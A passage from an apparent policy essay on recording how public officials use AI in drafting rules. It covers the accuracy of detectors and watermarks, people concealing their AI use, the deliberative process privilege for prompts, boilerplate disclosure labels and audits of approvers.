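One objection is that nobody could enforce such a duty, because software cannot reliably tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Early detectors were poor. OpenAI withdrew its own in July 2023, after reporting that it caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. In a 2023 test by Weixin Liang and colleagues, seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of the English essays by non-native speakers.

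The best detectors have improved a great deal. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago found in 2025 that Pangram almost never mistook human writing for AI writing, or the reverse, on medium and long passages. But some detectors look for predictable wording, which can be a problem with legal text. In 2023 one of them, GPTZero, classified the US Constitution as machine-written, probably because language models had nearly memorized it. Regulations repeat the language of statutes and earlier rules, so they may cause similar mistakes.

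Even a good detector can be wrong about many of the documents it flags when few texts are machine-written. Suppose an agency publishes 3,000 documents, a model drafted 60 of them, and a detector catches 80% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 48 model-drafted documents and about 29 human-written ones, so nearly four in ten flags would be false. If a model had drafted 600 of the documents, the same detector would flag 480 correctly and 24 wrongly, so only about one flag in twenty would be false.

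Watermarks are more reliable in principle. The model favors certain words in a hidden pattern that a checker with the right key can find, and Google has built watermarking into Gemini. But rewriting weakens the pattern, and factual text leaves the model less room to vary its words, so Dooling's point that AI text can pass undetected still holds for edited drafts.

A provenance record does not depend on an AI-text detector, but an auditor could use a detector to choose which documents to examine, then ask for their records. An empty record for a flagged document would give the auditor reason to question the person who wrote it, but not to punish them. No detector can show whether anybody checked the text, which matters more to the people subject to the rule than who or what wrote it.

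### Staff who do not report

Voluntary compliance also appears to be poor outside South Africa and the parliaments that Suvanto and colleagues studied. The clearest figures come from scientific publishing, where many journals require authors to disclose AI use. The American Association for Cancer Research ran the AI detector Pangram on manuscripts submitted to its journals and reported in 2025 that fewer than a quarter of the authors whose text showed signs of AI had disclosed it, although the submission form asked them to. Yongyuan He and Yi Bu searched about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 disclosed AI use.

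People have a reason to hide their use of AI. *The transparency dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. Rosário expected the same reaction from his council. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use than when the user admitted it, but that deters concealment only among people who expect to be caught.

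An employer can avoid relying on employees to admit they used AI by providing a tool that logs its own use. Those records may sit in an AI company's storage, however, and in 2024 Enid Zhou of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a digital rights group, questioned whether an agency could search them there. An agency can settle that question in its contract with the company.

Some employees will still use private accounts, as Tromsø's did, especially if the approved tool is worse. It would help to punish concealment but not honest use. Other officials may have learned from South Africa's suspensions, whatever their merits, that they risk punishment if they are found to have used ChatGPT at all.

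### Candor, boilerplate and unread drafts

Officials may write more guardedly if they expect strangers to read their prompts. In US law, the deliberative process privilege lets agencies withhold advice and drafts from before a decision so that staff can speak frankly. In *United States Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), the Supreme Court applied it even to drafts that turned out to be the agency's final view of a proposal. HUD's claim that the privilege covers AI prompts therefore has some basis. An official may write many prompts while working through a problem, some of them half-formed, and officials are not expected to publish every web search.

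An agency can, however, choose to release material that the privilege covers. The Freedom of the Press Foundation warns that if prompts are always exempt, the public could lose access to information about almost any policy involving AI. In *NLRB v. Sears* (1975), the Court held that the privilege does not protect reasoning that an agency adopts as the explanation for its final decision. If HUD publishes a model's explanation as its own reason for deleting a rule, it would therefore have trouble withholding that passage as private advice, although it could still try to withhold the prompt.

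A provenance record could protect officials' candor by covering only the exchanges whose text reached the final rule, and by staying confidential until the agency adopts the rule. It would be welcome if the record still made officials somewhat more cautious, because an official ought to hesitate before telling a model to reject every critical comment.

Labels are more likely than records to turn into boilerplate. California's sentence for police reports covers AI use "either fully or in part", so it reads the same whether the software wrote every word or fixed one paragraph. If most reports carry it, readers will stop noticing it, as Californians have with the state's chemical warnings in shops and parking garages. Australia requires many federal agencies to publish statements on how they use AI, and a private website tracks how much wording the statements share. According to APS AI Tracker's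 *National Archives of Australia*, the heading of that agency's statement also appears in 18 others. A shared heading is harmless, but comparing provenance records in the same way would quickly show whether a department was pasting one description of its "checks" into every file. Stock phrases are harder to use in a field that asks for the actual prompt or the number of minutes.

The hardest objection to answer is that recording how a rule was written does not make the approver read it. A chief nursing officer who spends two minutes on a policy will not read it more carefully because a form records the time. The record could even do harm, because a long list of completed checks would make the presumption of regularity harder to overcome. A busy approver could also ask the model to fill in the form.

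Someone needs to be able to check the record, as an FDA inspector can. An internal auditor could pick one policy a month, compare the claimed reading time with the policy's length, and ask the approver why a certain clause is there. Skitka's accountability experiment suggests that even occasional audits could change how approvers read.

Some approvers would write "30 minutes" without reading the text. But the document's log may show that they had it open for only two minutes, and an employer can discipline someone more easily for a false entry than for haste.
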